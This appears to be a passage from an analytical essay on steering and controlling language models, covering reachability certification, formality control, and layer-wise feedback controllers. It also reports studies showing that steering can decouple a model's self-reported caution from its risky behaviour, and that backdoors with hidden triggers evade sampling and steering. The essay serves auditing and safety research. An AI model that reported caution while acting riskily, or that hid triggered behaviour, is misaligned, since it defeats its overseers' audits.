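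Combining the two results into 57 tests of 104 samples would not give 95 percent confidence overall. Each test has its own 5 percent risk of error, so the chance that all 57 are right could be as low as 5 percent. GenCtrl therefore makes the individual tests stricter. To reach 95 percent overall, 62 starting prompts with 201 samples each would be enough, for a total of 12,462 conversations.

Passing this test is stronger evidence than failing it. GenCtrl keeps only the bins that every sampled starting prompt reached, so a single awkward prompt can make a model fail. If 95 percent of all starting prompts can reach a bin and the rest cannot, the bin meets the 90 percent standard but has only about a 5 percent chance of being kept after 57 sampled prompts. Cheng and colleagues overlook this case when they describe their estimate as never leaving out a controllable value.

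### Asking for a level of formality

The formality test used three small instruction-tuned models: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Mistral 7B wrote the conversation openings. The user then asked for a story with a randomly chosen formality between 0 and 100 percent, and a trained classifier scored the reply. If the score did not match the request, the user's next message gave the requested and actual scores and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Conversations could last up to five turns.

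Without examples in the first message, none of the models covered the whole range in five turns, and all three tended to produce formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B was the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09.

The examples were short texts labelled 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent formal, and Qwen3-4B tended to copy the nearest one and change a few words. For a request of 25.65 percent, the nearest example was "Wow I'm so tired." The model wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27, and then "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24. The control succeeded, but it relied on someone having already found a text close to the target.

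Feedback often made the models overshoot, even though the user told them exactly how far off they were. Sometimes it had almost no effect. When the user asked for 96.31 percent formality, Qwen3-4B's first reply scored 99.72. The user kept objecting that the replies were too formal, but the model kept producing versions of "Kindly proceed to the designated location", which scored about the same.

Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters without examples, apparently in a single turn (the results caption gives one turn, the main text five). Coverage of the range kept improving up to the largest model, but calibration improved little above 4 billion parameters. The 14B model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, as would a model that gave every story a formality of exactly 0.5. Random scores would miss by 0.33. However, the 14B model's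 scores tended to rise with the requested formality.

All of these experiments controlled the models with prompts, although GenCtrl can also treat the strength of a control vector as the input. Hitting an exact degree is therefore difficult with prompts too, and a control vector that misses a target formality of 0.3 may be doing no worse than a written request.

A model can meet a precise request and still fail a looser one. Given five examples, Gemma3-4B could produce 80 percent of the string lengths from 1 to 10 characters, and it usually produced the exact length requested. But it failed when asked only for an odd or an even number, a request that half of all whole numbers would satisfy. Qwen3-4B passed that test perfectly, but when asked for a sentence with a certain average word length, it covered only 7 percent of the range, compared with 61 percent for Gemma3-4B, and often fell back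 on stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. Neither model was better at everything, so passing one test is weak evidence that a model will pass another.

The results also depend on which requests the team sampled. Cheng and colleagues had checked that some input could produce even the extreme formality scores, so the gaps in coverage show that the sampled requests failed, and a better one might have worked. They warn that a guarantee doesn't carry over to different inputs, starting prompts or scorers.

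The number of samples needed grows quickly as more attributes are tested together. Three attributes with ten bins each can combine in 1,000 ways. Detecting every combination that appears in at least 0.1% of replies would take about 9,900 samples for each starting prompt, or fewer if some combinations never occur.

### Correcting a model while it runs

The user in the formality test ran a feedback loop by measuring the reply, comparing it with the target and sending a correction. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, November 2026) proposes building such loops into generative models at every level. It presents the method from GenCtrl, which Amo Alonso also worked on, as one part of a larger programme.

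They argue that training cannot prepare a model for every user, task and situation, so something has to check what the model is doing and correct it as it runs. Engineers control jet engines and chemical plants this way, without being able to predict everything that happens inside them. They measure a few important quantities and adjust the system when these drift.

Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a language model as four nested processes. Information moves between tokens within a layer, activations pass from layer to layer, the text grows token by token, and the finished reply changes what the user or the outside world does next. Each process could have its own controller.

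Their clearest example acts between layers. A sensor, which is a linear formula fitted to labelled activations, estimates how strongly the attribute is present in an activation h:

reading = w · h + b

The operator sets an allowed range for the reading. If the reading is inside the range, nothing happens. If it is outside, the controller makes the smallest change that brings it back to the nearest edge:

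change to h = (nearest edge − reading) × w / ‖w‖²

Suppose w is (0.3, −0.1), b is zero and the allowed range for formality is 0.6 to 0.8. An activation of (2, 2) gives a reading of 0.4. The controller adds 0.2 × (3, −1), or (0.6, −0.2), which raises the reading to 0.6. An activation of (4, 2) gives a reading of 1.0, so the controller adds (−0.6, 0.2), which lowers the reading to 0.8. An ordinary control vector would have made both activations more formal.

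A controller that leaves acceptable activations alone should have fewer side effects, for the same reason that value-filtered decoding changes few replies that were already safe. In earlier experiments that Amo Alonso and Pavone cite, this kind of controller made Llama 3 8B's text less negative without making it less natural. It also slowed a simulated robot without lowering its success rate.

However, the mathematics guarantees only the sensor's reading at one layer, and later layers can still change how the attribute appears in the text. The sensor also relies on a straight line through the activations tracking the attribute, an assumption that Hewitt's vectors call into question. The correction at each layer is calculated without accounting for the corrections at other layers.

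No one has yet combined controllers for all four processes. The controllers in the article operate independently, even though a user's new message, for example, can change a token-level controller's target. Control theory has methods for coordinating fast and slow loops, but Amo Alonso and Pavone write that no one has applied them here, and they call their framework "far from being a finished theory". The formality test also shows that feedback alone is not enough. The model received an exact measurement of its error and still overshot, because a written correction doesn't change the output by a predictable amount.

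Amo Alonso and Pavone suggest that regulators could use reachability tests to certify models. They overstate the case when they argue that such a certificate, unlike a benchmark score, does not depend on a particular distribution of prompts. The sampling formula works for any distribution, but each result applies only to the one the tester sampled. They present nearly half of the formality scale as certified out of Gemma3-4B's reach when its first message contained no examples, but the same model covered the whole scale when that message included five. A certificate would need to list the inputs it covers, and a regulator would have to ask whether real users would stick to them.

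### What a model reports and what it does

A feedback loop controls only what its sensor measures, and no sensor can measure whether a model will cause harm in some future situation. In practice, an operator might instead steer a broad trait such as caution, check that the model now describes itself as cautious, and hope that it also makes more cautious decisions.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this hope in October on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B. They measured behaviour with two games from psychology. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to pump up a balloon. Going further brings a larger reward but a greater risk of loss. They measured self-report with two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness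 to take risks.

The researchers ran the games and questionnaires in separate conversations but added the same vector at the same layers and strength in both. They counted an effect only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors. The table shows how many combinations of vector, model and test met this standard.

| Source of the vector | Behaviour in games | Answers to questionnaires |
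|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers or of personality types | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Typical effect no larger than random |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Vectors built from descriptions, including a persona vector for risk-taking, changed how the models described themselves but not how they played, even when the steering was stronger.

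Vectors from instructions seem to be an exception, but much of their effect on the games came from superficial cues. One instruction was to "flip as many cards as possible", which favours large numbers as well as risk. When the researchers removed the parts of the vectors that matched such cues, 32 percent of the effect on behaviour remained, compared with 74 percent for vectors from the model's own choices.

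The vectors from the model's own choices had by far the largest effect on behaviour, but only 7 percent of that effect carried over from one game to the other. A vector that reliably makes a model turn over more cards may therefore have little to do with a general willingness to take risks.

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed self-report:

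combined vector ∝ (1 − β) × behaviour vector ± β × self-report vector

Here β sets the balance between the two. With a plus sign, behaviour and self-report moved in the same direction in 91 percent of cases, and with a minus sign, in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make it report more caution while taking more risks, and a questionnaire-based audit would give the wrong result.

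The study covers one trait in mid-sized models, and it measures single choices by the probabilities of the possible answers. It doesn't show what happens over a long task, where a model's description of itself becomes part of the context for its later decisions. Training might link a model's self-description to its behaviour more closely than steering does. Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning models on risky choices led them to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Still, the result is a direct counterexample to the idea that controlling a stated trait also controls the matching behaviour.

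### Behaviour that appears only with a trigger

Backdoors are harder to audit than risk-taking because the auditor may not know what to measure. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model to appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Random sampling is a poor way to find one. By GenCtrl's formula, an auditor who sorts replies into safe and unsafe needs 3,688 samples to detect either kind if it occurs at least once in 1,000 replies. But if none of the sampled prompts contains the trigger, the test will miss even a backdoor that works every time.

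In principle, steering could suppress bad behaviour in general, without anyone first having to find the trigger. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals upload most of these models, and users can't easily tell whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

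The steering direction came from a probe that the AI company Anthropic had developed to detect when backdoored models were about to misbehave. The probe is built from a handful of general questions, so building it requires no knowledge of the trigger. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single setting switched off the backdoor throughout a family of models without also breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor would not normally know the trigger.

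The probe may still be useful for detection. A direction can separate two groups of activations well but be poor for steering, as linear probes were in AxBench. Anthropic suggested that the signal its probe detected might be strong partly because of how the researchers inserted the backdoors. Models with backdoors from another source might lack that signal.

The results for finding backdoors are not much better. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that an auditor knows the harmful action and wants to find what triggers it. They trained vectors that made a model perform the action without the trigger, and compared these vectors with the features of a sparse autoencoder to infer the trigger's meaning. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark from 2026, found that some techniques can flag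 a tampered model, but none reliably uncovers the backdoor itself.

Successfully steering a broad trait is weak evidence of control over a specific or hidden behaviour. A vector can make a model sound cautious in thousands of ordinary replies without changing a behaviour that appears in none of them.

### Where coarse control is still useful

Coarse control can still be useful for safety, because many properties people want to change are properties of the text itself. If a vector reduces sycophancy, as Raj's did, the model's replies are the behaviour, and a grader can measure it directly. Persona vectors can also help undo a trait like sycophancy after fine-tuning, if someone then tests the behaviour itself. The gap between what a model reports and what it does matters most when people treat its words as a proxy for a decision it makes elsewhere.

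Steering can also give auditors leads. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, using the first few tokens of random text. Adding the difference to the model's activations during generation produces text that resembles the fine-tuning data, which can reveal what the training was about. The auditor doesn't have to guess the subject in advance but needs the original model. The original is often available for an altered open model, though the method might pick up the publicly known change and miss a smaller hidden one.

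For this purpose, the vector need not be precise or free of side effects. If it brings out a suspicious behaviour, the auditor can look for ordinary prompts that produce the same behaviour. If it brings out nothing, the auditor learns much less, because the search may have missed the right direction.

Before relying on steering to make a model safer, an operator should test the behaviour itself in more than one task, including the situations where a failure would do the most damage. When the model's activations are available, Kocielnik and colleagues recommend also checking whether the vectors that change self-report overlap with those that change behaviour, and whether a vector still works after removing superficial cues such as a preference for large numbers.
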